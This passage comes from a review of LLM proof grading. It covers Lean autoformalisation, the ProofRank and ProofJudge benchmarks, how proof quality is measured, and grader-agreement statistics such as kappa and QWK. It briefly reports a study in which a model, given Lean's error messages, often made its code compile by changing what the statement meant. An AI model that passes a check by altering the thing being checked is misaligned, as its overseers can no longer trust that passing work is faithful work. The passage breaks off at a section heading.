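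Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, a June 2026 post on a Stanford website, argues from this that benchmarks such as *QEDBENCH* measure the wrong thing. The argument has four steps:

1. People use LLM graders because they can't check long arguments line by line, but a computer can do that once the argument is formal.
2. The hard part of formalising is translating the statement of the theorem. Given a correct statement, an AI agent can write the proof.
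3. Lean then checks the reasoning. Several LLM graders can agree on the same mistake, whereas the kernel doesn't depend on any model's opinion.
4. The only job left for a judge is to decide whether the formal statement means what people intended.

The second step has held up well for writing proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. That completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise (Xena, *FLT*, 2026).

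Ordinary research papers can also be formalised. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that two of his joint papers were formalised in Lean within a month of a colleague suggesting it in February 2026. By November, more than a dozen mathematicians in his field had verified papers this way. Taylor found that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check that a model had formalised his papers correctly.

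Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, although Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one unprompted. Developers responded with more independent checkers, some with formal proofs of their own soundness. With several of these in use, it is reasonable to accept Miranda's third step.

### Translating the statement

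A correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose someone translates the irrationality of √2 into Lean as "no natural numbers p and q satisfy p² = 2q²". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so p = q = 0 is a counterexample. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows the same mistake in a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Statements that are too weak are more dangerous than false ones, because no proof of a false statement will compile. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. One faulty translation of this theorem is true simply because each point can be compared with itself. The instructions for an AI agent in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) list statements that compile but have the wrong meaning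 as the "#1 failure mode".

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested whether Lean code that compiles also preserves the meaning of the original statement, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two LLM graders accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real translation errors. Lean's error messages were part of the cause, because the model often fixed the code by changing its meaning. When GPT-5.2 could see the messages but had no other tools, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, while the number that the graders accepted rose only from 45 to 127.

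Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, produced code that compiled for about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2 graded the translations and rejected 54. A closer review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of these, so most of the rejections were the grader's mistakes or came from defective textbook statements. The review did not cover the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, for textbook mathematics in late 2026, judging a translation may be harder for an LLM than producing one.

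People also disagree about what counts as a faithful translation. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

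Checking the statement can take a lot of work in research mathematics. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the definitions needed just to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

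The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written proof in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the proof established exactly that statement.

### A proof of the theorem is not a grade for the solution

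Miranda's argument works best when the question is whether a theorem is true. A teacher already knows that √2 is irrational and wants to know whether the student's solution proves it. If an AI agent proves the theorem in Lean, that doesn't correct the false reason in the student's solution.

Grading the solution itself requires translating each step into a formal language. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this and uses an LLM to check whether each formal step matches the original in its objects, direction and role in the argument. The LLM then has to assess many translations instead of one. A translator can also hide a mistake by correcting it. If a student writes "any number that divides p² also divides p" and the translator replaces it with the true statement that if 2 divides p², then 2 divides p, Lean will accept the step despite the student's mistake.

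Formal and informal versions can differ in research too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were withdrawn because of a sign error, which supports Miranda's case for formal checking. But among the 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the paired versions differ in subtle or significant ways. So a reader can't assume that the written argument is sound just because the accompanying code compiles.

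Most students and mathematicians still write in natural language, and Gohr and colleagues give several reasons why formal tools are rare in teaching. Students must learn a new syntax and give more detail than professionals do, and a promising but unfinished attempt gets little or no credit. In some geometry exercises, turning the text into a precise mathematical question is a large part of the work, so a formal statement would give away much of the solution. Lean's automated tools can also complete steps that a student couldn't do by hand. Mathlib already contains the theorem that √2 is irrational, so a student could simply cite it in one line.

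A checked proof can also be very hard to understand. When OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the Lean version left little doubt that the result was correct, but Avigad and colleagues call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". They argue that the value of formalising a theorem nobody doubted lies in what mathematicians can do with the result. *Epistemic Value of Proof* likewise criticises the view that correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

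## Clarity and optimality: comparing solutions that are already correct

Two complete and rigorous solutions can still differ in quality, since one may be easier to read or reach the answer with much less work. *MC-NEST* scores such differences under clarity (easy to follow, with unambiguous notation) and optimality (efficiency and elegance). A solver can usually make a solution clearer by rewriting it, but making it more optimal often requires a different method.

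### Four meanings of "optimal"

Suppose three solvers add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first adds them term by term, getting 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and reaches 5,050 after 99 additions. The second pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on up to 50 with 51. Each of the 50 pairs sums to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. The third quotes the formula n(n + 1)/2 and substitutes n = 100.

| Solution | Length | Computation | Ideas needed | Insight |
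|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding term by term | Long | 99 additions | Addition only | Gives the total but no reason for it |
| Pairing | Short | One addition, one multiplication | Rearranging the sum | Shows why the total is 50 × 101 |
| Quoting the formula | Shortest | One addition, one multiplication, one halving | A formula learned earlier | None, unless the solver derives the formula |

Each of the three solutions is the best in at least one column. A grader who has to give a single optimality score must decide which column matters most, and the *MC-NEST* prompt leaves that decision to GPT-4o.

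Clarity is separate from optimality. Suppose the second solver writes "1 + 100 = 101 × 50 = 5050". The method is as good as before, but read literally, the line means that 101 equals 5,050. Most readers will work out what the solver meant, and splitting the line in two would fix it.

### What mathematicians mean by "elegant", "efficient" and "clear"

In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They then used factor analysis to find which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

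The adjectives formed four main groups, which Inglis and Aberdein call aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. They set aside a fifth group of words, such as "careless" and "crude", that few participants thought fitted their proof. The four dimensions were almost independent, so how intricate a reader finds a proof is a poor guide to how beautiful they find it.

In mathematicians' ratings, "elegant" fell under aesthetics, with "beautiful" and "ingenious", while "efficient" fell under utility, with "practical" and "useful". The optimality criterion in *MC-NEST* therefore combines elegance and efficiency, which mathematicians rate largely separately.

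Clarity and rigour were more closely related, because "clear", "unambiguous" and "rigorous" all belonged to precision. However, "clear" was linked almost as strongly to a lack of intricacy. GPT-4o's nearly equal average scores for clarity and rigour in *MC-NEST* might reflect a similar link.

In the survey, the correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.15 between "elegant" and "simple", and 0.75 between "beautiful" and "elegant". Many mathematicians have nevertheless written that beautiful proofs are simple. Inglis and Aberdein suggest this is because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one.

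More than half of the participants were PhD students, and the proofs came from papers and books, so the words might group differently for homework. Each participant also rated a different proof, so the survey shows which qualities readers associate with each other, but not whether two readers would agree about the same proof.

### Why correctness comes first

Inglis and Aberdein point out that an invalid argument can't be a beautiful proof, because it isn't a proof. Checking correctness first also has a practical purpose, since a wrong solution could otherwise score very well for optimality. Suppose a fourth solver writes that the numbers from 1 to 100 average 50, so their sum is 100 × 50 = 5,000. The average is really 50.5, but the solution is short, needs hardly any computation and uses a simple idea.

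In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested how much wrong solutions distort a comparison. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 competition problems at high-school level, each with a known final answer. They had 13 language models write full proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, then checked that the final answer was right and that no important step was missing. In a check of 200 solutions, this filter made 13 mistakes, and in 10 of them it accepted an incomplete solution.

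The main results compare two models on a problem only if both solved it. When Petrov and colleagues removed this condition, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases, while those of the other eight rose in 26 of 32. Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only 34% of the problems, rose from seventh to first in the ranking for avoiding computation. Many of its wrong solutions were high-level arguments that skipped the difficult work.

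Checking the final answer alone removed only part of this distortion. A marker who gives points for optimality should therefore read the whole argument first and give those points only if the argument is correct.

### How ProofRank measures quality

ProofRank has five measures. The first is conciseness. GPT-OSS-120B shortens each solution as much as it can while keeping the logic intact, and a program computes the compressibility ratio

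C(p) = |p| / |shortened p|,

where |p| is the number of English words in solution p. A 700-word solution that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5. The solution with the lower ratio wins, unless the two ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger one. Ratios of 3.5 and 3.3 count as a tie, because their difference of 0.2 is less than 0.35. A ratio of 3.1 would beat 3.5.

This ratio measures padding, which is only one reason a solution may be long. The 99 additions in the first solution above contain almost no words, and the shortening prompt requires keeping all critical computations. Without commentary, that solution could therefore be rated as concise as the pairing solution. Petrov and colleagues chose the ratio partly because some problems need a long proof however well the solver writes.

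For the next two measures, GPT-OSS-120B compares two solutions and picks the better one. Computational ease means avoiding heavy algebra, long lists of cases and other laborious calculation. Cognitive simplicity means using accessible techniques and few non-obvious connections. Pairing should rank above term-by-term addition for computational ease but below it for cognitive simplicity.

The last two measures, diversity and adaptivity, describe a model rather than a single solution. For diversity, each model solves a problem four times, and an LLM groups the correct solutions by technique. The score rises as the solutions spread over more techniques. For adaptivity, the model must solve a problem using a particular technique taken from a human solution. It succeeds only if its solution is correct and the technique is central to it. This test covers 445 techniques across 237 problems.

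Petrov and colleagues turn the wins and losses into ratings. Leaving aside a correction for the order in which the judge sees the solutions, a model rated d points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 73% of comparisons. The same lead in chess ratings would mean about 91%.

### Accurate models can be wordy

The table shows six of the 13 models. The length ratio is the average of C(p), and the last three columns are ratings.

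| Model | Problems solved | Length ratio | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 2.78 | 850 | 829 | 1182 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 |

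Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were about 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. The model often restated the goal, defined its steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would beat it on conciseness in about 99% of comparisons. The prompt required careful explanation of every step, which probably made all the solutions longer, but every model received the same prompt.

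The figure of 3.5 also depends on which model does the shortening. Grok 4.1 Fast cut more words than GPT-OSS-120B, but the ranking of the models was mostly the same with either one.

Models differed much less in cognitive simplicity. The highest and lowest ratings were 242 points apart, so the top model would win only about 65% of its comparisons with the bottom one.

Accuracy was a poor guide to most of these qualities. Its rank correlation with adaptivity was 0.89, as expected, since a solution has to be correct to count as adaptive. Its correlations with the other four measures were between 0.2 and 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with only 13 models. Still, the three most accurate models also had the three highest ratings for computational ease, so accuracy and quality don't have to conflict.

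Qwen3.5-397B came fourth for computational ease despite solving fewer problems than any of the other 12 models. In geometry, it tended to look for an idea where other models calculated with coordinates. It might also have benefited from being compared mainly on easier problems. To test for this kind of effect, Petrov and colleagues repeated the analysis on 131 problems that at least nine models had solved, and the rankings hardly changed.

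Users can ask a model for a different style, but it may then solve fewer problems. Asking for less computation or more standard methods lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for the median model. A mild request for brevity lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and a stronger one by 10.9, because models left out steps or stated them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 points under the stronger request. That prompt also left out the usual instructions to show all computations and make the proof self-contained, so the request for brevity may not explain the whole loss.

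An earlier abstract of *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, for ICML 2026, reported "significant trade-offs" between quality and correctness. The revised paper, which includes models released in July and August 2026, describes the trade-off from changing a model's style as often moderate.

### Checking the measures against people

Three of the paper's authors and one outsider with IMO-level experience compared pairs of solutions by hand. They also judged elegance and insight, which ProofRank doesn't rate. Agreement between two raters on a pair counted as 100% if they gave the same verdict, 50% if only one called it a tie, and 0% if they chose opposite solutions.

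| Quality | Agreement between people | Agreement of ProofRank's measure with people |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Insight | 85.1% | – |
| Elegance | 83.0% | – |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people about computational ease and cognitive simplicity roughly as often as people agreed with each other. But the human raters' instructions for computational ease included undefined symbols and inconsistent notation as well as calculation. Those are problems with clarity, so this result doesn't show that people or models can judge the amount of computation separately from clarity.

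The raters found it much harder to agree on conciseness. When two Gemini models solved a geometry problem by the same calculation, one in 491 words and the other in 987, both raters found the longer solution wordier and saw no other difference. They disagreed about two solutions to a number theory problem. One solution gave the same quantity three names, and the other contained filler such as "the maximum is securely achieved". One rater objected more to the multiple names, and the other objected more to the filler.

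Petrov and colleagues argue that a fixed formula avoids this problem because it measures how much of the text can be cut instead of where a reader notices padding. This makes the measure repeatable, but it is still not a good predictor of which solution a particular reader will find concise, since 60% agreement is not far above chance. Counting words did worse, at 42.3%.

A longer solution can also be the more elegant one. One problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. Any rook that isn't on the border must have at least one direction with no other rook in it, so the border square at the end of that direction is empty. Different inner rooks leave different border squares empty. Each inner rook could move to its own empty border square, so there can't be more rooks than border squares. The border has 8,096 squares, and filling them all satisfies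 the rule.

Step-3.5-Flash gave a version of this argument in 653 words. Gemini 3 Flash reached the same answer in 526 words by counting overlapping sets of rooks. Both raters found the longer solution wordier, but also more elegant, more insightful and easier in both ideas and computation. A grader that measured optimality by length would have preferred the shorter solution, contrary to the raters' judgement.

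Comparing solutions in pairs worked much better than scoring them individually. When an LLM scored each solution from 0 to 10, it agreed with people on only about 66% of pairs for both computational ease and cognitive simplicity. The human raters had also started with a scale, from 0 to 5, and found the results too noisy to use. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the 0–100 optimality scores in *MC-NEST*.

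Even a pairwise verdict can be unreliable on its own. GPT-OSS-120B picked a winner between two almost identical solutions that both raters had called a tie for computation. Such errors tend to average out over the hundreds of comparisons behind a model's rating, but not when a student is marked on one solution.

### Judging proofs that Lean has already checked

Formal proofs make it easier to separate quality from correctness, because Lean has already checked the reasoning. They can still be hard to read or maintain, so volunteers review every proposed addition to Mathlib and often send it back for changes. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) uses this review process to test LLM graders. Its test set contains 218 declarations (mostly named results with their proofs), each in the version first submitted and the version Mathlib eventually accepted.

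The grader scores one version at a time and is not told that another exists. It gives 1 to 10 points for each of five qualities: use of existing library results, use of Lean's automated tools, clear structure, a well-chosen statement, and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. A program combines these into a final score. The grader can also search Mathlib as it stood when the author submitted the proof. It succeeds if it gives the accepted version the higher score.

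Six models did this in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at about $1.39 per pair. Two open-weight models reached about 70% at roughly a tenth of the cost.

In one case, the original author had re-proved a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced the proof with a single line. The graders could find the existing result by searching, and all six gave the original a lower score in every run. Reusing a known result is an improvement in a library, though in many first-year exercises it is not.

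These results may somewhat overstate the models' ability. Claude Sonnet 5 also helped select the pairs, choosing ones with significant differences, so the test probably contains fewer close calls than ordinary reviewing. The models may also have seen the accepted versions in training, since those are public.

The graders were also inconsistent. Rerunning a grader on the same declarations changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Caldwell ran each grader three times and warns that a single run can show differences between graders that disappear when the run is repeated. A reviewer could use such a grader to find possible improvements, but shouldn't reject a proof because of one score.

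### Is elegance just a matter of taste?

If elegance is only a matter of taste, a score for it reflects the grader more than the solution. The best evidence for this view comes from *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), in which 112 mathematicians rated the same short proof. The proof shows that if a finite set of points doesn't lie on a single line, some line passes through exactly two of them. It comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of especially beautiful proofs, which describes it as "simply the best".

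The participants disagreed widely about the proof's aesthetics. About 60% rated it below the midpoint of the scale, and 32% rated it above. Neither their field nor their career stage predicted their ratings. They also disagreed about how intricate, useful and precise the proof was. These ratings cover only one proof, however, and others might produce more agreement.

Inglis and Aberdein found in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic* that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tend to move towards other people's. Human raters should therefore score elegance before they see anyone else's score, or their agreement may partly reflect conformity.

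By contrast, the human raters for ProofRank agreed about elegance 83% of the time. They had a written description of elegance, which favours symmetry and clever shortcuts over brute force, and they only had to choose between two solutions. The mathematicians in the other study rated a single proof against adjectives with no descriptions. Two people who both prefer pairing to term-by-term addition might still rate the pairing 3 and 5 out of 5, so some of the mathematicians' disagreement may come from the scale.

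ProofRank also had few raters, and three of them had worked on the project together. The rater from outside the project agreed with them on elegance 72.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% among the three, although this covers just 22 pairs.

Petrov and colleagues accept that quality is subjective. For example, a short argument may suit an expert but not a beginner. They argue that concrete properties can still be measured without ranking people's tastes. They treat a higher score as always better on only one of their five measures, adaptivity.

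This reply works well for computational ease and cognitive simplicity, where the LLM judge's ratings mostly matched people's. It is weaker for conciseness, because the formula's scores are repeatable but don't closely match readers' judgments. It also doesn't justify a single score for optimality, since someone still has to decide how much each property counts. A teacher can avoid that problem by naming the property in the exercise, for example, asking for the sum from 1 to 100 without adding the terms one by one.

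Insight is harder to specify this way, although it may be what a teacher values most in the pairing solution. The human raters agreed about it 85% of the time, but Petrov and colleagues do not report testing whether an LLM grader can recognise it.

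## Measuring agreement, and how far human graders agree with each other

A grader that "agrees with experts 90% of the time" may be good or poor, depending on how many of the proofs were valid, what counts as agreement, and how reliable the experts are. Experts make mistakes and don't all apply the same standard.

### Agreement on pass or fail

Suppose experts grade 100 proofs and pass 68 of them. An LLM grader passes the same 68, but also passes 22 of the 32 flawed proofs.

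| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM grader passes | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| LLM grader fails | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of proofs that get the same verdict from both graders, here (68 + 10)/100 = 78%. That is only 10 percentage points above the 68% that a grader would reach by passing every proof without reading it.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Imagine that both sides keep their pass rates but hand out verdicts at random. Both would then pass a proof with probability 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612 and both would fail it with probability 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.032, so the chance agreement is 64.4%. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement, then

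κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.78 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The grader that passes everything gets 0.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the valid proofs that the grader passes and the flawed proofs that it fails:

½ × (68/68 + 10/32) ≈ 66%.

Guessing gives 50%. Reporting the two shares separately is also useful because they show what kind of mistake the grader makes. This one never fails a valid proof but misses more than two thirds of the flawed ones.

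Another grader could also reach 78% agreement by failing 11 of the valid proofs and passing 11 of the flawed ones. Its kappa would be 0.49 and its balanced accuracy 75%. Someone who wants to catch mistakes would prefer this grader, despite the valid proofs it fails.

Kappa also depends on the share of proofs that are valid. A grader that judges 90% of valid proofs and 90% of flawed proofs correctly has a kappa of 0.80 if half the proofs are valid, but only 0.59 if nine in ten are. Its balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

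### Agreement on scores

Scores from 0 to 7 need other statistics, because a 6 is much closer to a 7 than a 0 is. Let eᵢ be the expert's score for proof i, gᵢ the grader's score, and n the number of proofs.

- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the scores, (1/n) Σ |gᵢ − eᵢ|.
- The mean bias keeps the sign, (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − eᵢ), so a positive value means that the grader is generous.
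- The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With ḡ and ē as the average scores, it is r = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² × Σ (eᵢ − ē)²).
- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − Σ wₐᵦOₐᵦ / Σ wₐᵦEₐᵦ. Here Oₐᵦ is the share of proofs with score a from one side and b from the other, Eₐᵦ is the share expected by chance, and the weight wₐᵦ is (a − b)²/49 on a 0–7 scale.

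The 49 cancels out, so QWK simplifies to 1 minus a ratio. The ratio is the average squared difference between the two scores, divided by the average squared difference if the scores were paired at random.

Two invented graders show how far these statistics can diverge.

| | Scores for four proofs | Exact matches | MAE | Bias | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0, 1, 2, 5 | – | – | – | – | – |
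| Grader A | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0% | 2 | +2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Grader B | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 75% | 1 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Two graders score the same four proofs. Grader A always adds two points, so its scores correlate perfectly with the correct ones, although every score is wrong. Grader B scores three proofs exactly right but gives 1 point to a proof worth 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) favours Grader A because it squares the errors, so one error of four points counts as much as four errors of two points.

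Which grader is better depends on whether Grader A's grades can be corrected. Comparing them with a few expert grades would show that they are two points too high, and subtracting two points would then make them perfect. Without that correction, Grader B gives most solvers a fairer mark. A grader with a bias near 0 can still be inaccurate. For example, a grader that adds two points to half the proofs and subtracts two from the rest has a bias of 0 and an MAE of 2.

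### Why averages agree better than single grades

Researchers who compare AI models usually care about each model's average score, which can be accurate even when individual grades are not. Suppose a grader is always two points too high or too low, with equal probability. It would be a poor way to mark one student's proof, but over 100 proofs most of the errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only about 2/√100 = 0.2 points.

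If three models' true averages are 2, 4 and 6 points, this grader will almost always rank them correctly, and its averages will correlate almost perfectly with the experts'. A high correlation between model averages is therefore good evidence that the models are ranked correctly, but weak evidence that the grader can mark a single proof accurately.

The same cancellation happens when a grader marks one proof several times. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on 90 human-graded proofs. Grades from one run had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grades, and grades averaged over five runs had a correlation of 0.73.

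Averaging over more proofs doesn't remove a constant error. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 scored proofs 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 with the same rubrics. This doesn't affect the ranking if one of them grades every solver, because all the scores shift equally. But if Gemini 2.5 grades some solvers and Gemini 3.1 grades the others, the difference could reverse a close ranking. An error that favours one solver is worse, because it distorts the ranking even with a single grader and any number of proofs.

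### How often experts agree with each other

All these statistics treat the expert's score as correct. Some researchers have tested that assumption by having a second expert grade the same proofs.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced TROJAN-Bench, a set of solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They took reference solutions and planted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. The table compares their experts with those from two earlier datasets.

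| Source | Proofs with more than one human rater | Scale | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | About 10% of 5,062 | Pass or fail | 90.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 41% of 435 | 0–7 | 87.5% within one point |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by people | All 48 | 0–7 | 58% exact, 85% within one point |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by an LLM | 50 in an audit | 0–7 | 51% exact, 100% within one point |

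The 13 raters for *The Open Proof Corpus* had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. They had guidelines on how many omissions and slips a correct proof may contain, and they could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted. If each rater makes mistakes independently with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

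which gives p ≈ 5%. If both pass 43% of proofs, the share of correct proofs in the corpus, their kappa is about 0.80.

It is optimistic to assume that the raters err independently. *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that most disagreements arose because one rater had overlooked an error. Both raters will sometimes miss an error that is hard to see and agree on the wrong verdict, so the true error rate is probably above 5%.

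For most of the project, the raters also saw a list of possible problems that OpenAI's o4-mini had flagged in each proof. They found these lists helpful, and their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts didn't change significantly after the lists were introduced. The lists may still have affected the raters' agreement with each other, since two people with the same hints are likely to notice the same errors.

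On the project website for their dataset, Ma and colleagues state that raters achieved "over 90% agreement" on 40% of the solutions, but they don't define agreement. The table's lower figure, 87.5%, comes from the paper and is clearly defined, so it is the better one to cite. Still, agreement within one point can be easy to achieve. If 70% of the proofs in a set deserve 0 or 1, a rater who gives every proof a 1 will be within one point at least 70% of the time.

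Two experts graded the 48 solutions in TROJAN-Bench independently, with the marking scheme and a reference solution on screen. Their scores differed by 0.62 points on average and by more than two points on three solutions. The correlation between their scores was 0.89, but the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was only 0.76.

Their average scores were almost the same, so a constant offset can't explain that gap. When the averages are equal,

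QWK = r × 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two experts' scores. If both figures come from the same 48 pairs, one expert's scores must have been spread about 1.8 times as widely as the other's. Correlation ignores this kind of stretching, just as it ignores Grader A's two extra points.

For the audit, two experts marked 50 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors. They never differed by more than one point, yet their QWK was 0.78, hardly higher than before. When scores lie close together, randomly paired scores also differ less, so raters must agree more closely to reach the same QWK. This is also a reason to be careful with fixed thresholds. Ospanov and colleagues cite a testing-industry guideline that sets a QWK of 0.70 as the threshold for accepting automated scoring in education, but warn that it isn't a universal rule.

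### Mathematicians' differing standards

The competition raters followed the same instructions and, when grading on the 0–7 scale, used marking schemes. Without such guidance, experts can disagree even about whether an elementary argument is a proof.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident, but most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

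Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. But their study used only one argument, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements arise. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a visual one, but more than 98% agreed on the other three.

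Those three arguments used standard methods, as most student and competition solutions do. Many of the mathematicians also knew that others might disagree with them about the two unusual arguments. Real differences in standards may therefore be fairly rare in pass-or-fail grading, and occur mostly with proofs that raters can recognise as borderline.

Deciding how many points to deduct for a gap is harder. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four professors scored six student proofs on a 10-point scale, and their scores for several proofs differed by at least 3 points.

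Some of this variation comes from what raters know about the solver. Miller, Infante and Weber (2018) studied nine mathematicians at one US university in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, and Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) reanalysed the interviews in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*. One of the three theorems in the study was that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. The proof uses the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 101. Any whole number j from 2 to 101 divides both 101! and j, so it divides 101! + j, which is therefore not prime.

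Each theorem came with a complete proof and a shorter version that left out some details. The mathematicians first saw the shorter version as a colleague's lecture material, and most accepted it. They were more critical when the interviewer presented the same text as a student's work and asked for a score out of 10. One mathematician would have accepted the shorter proof about 100 consecutive numbers from a real analysis student, but was less convinced by it from a student in a first course on proofs.

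A gap that is harmless in a colleague's proof may be the very step a student's exercise is meant to test, so judging the two differently isn't necessarily inconsistent. The interviews also showed that course goals, technical requirements and the type of assessment affected the grading. Two careful raters who imagine different courses can therefore give the same proof different scores. When the solver is an AI model, raters have no obvious course to imagine, so the instructions should specify which standard to apply.

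Raters without enough training can agree with each other and still be wrong. Weber (2008) describes interviews with 16 highly qualified high-school teachers, many of whom were willing to accept flawed arguments as proofs. In another study, future primary-school teachers often judged an argument by its layout, accepting flawed arguments in a familiar two-column format and rejecting valid ones in paragraphs. Two raters who both judged this way would have a high kappa.

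Clarity and elegance leave more room for differences of taste. In Inglis and Aberdein's survey about a single short proof, the disagreement was partly systematic. *As Thurston Says* describes three groups of raters: one rated the proof highly for aesthetics, precision and usefulness, another found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third rated it low on everything, so an average over all three would match almost nobody's opinion.

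Comparing proofs may produce more agreement than rating them one at a time. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same statement by how well they explain it, and found extremely high agreement. The two studies asked about different qualities, explanatory value and beauty, so their results may differ because of the question as well as the method. But the high agreement fits the experience of ProofRank's raters, who switched from rating proofs on a scale to comparing them in pairs.

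### Marking schemes, second markers and discussion

Competition organisers can reduce disagreement in three ways, and each one deals with a different cause.

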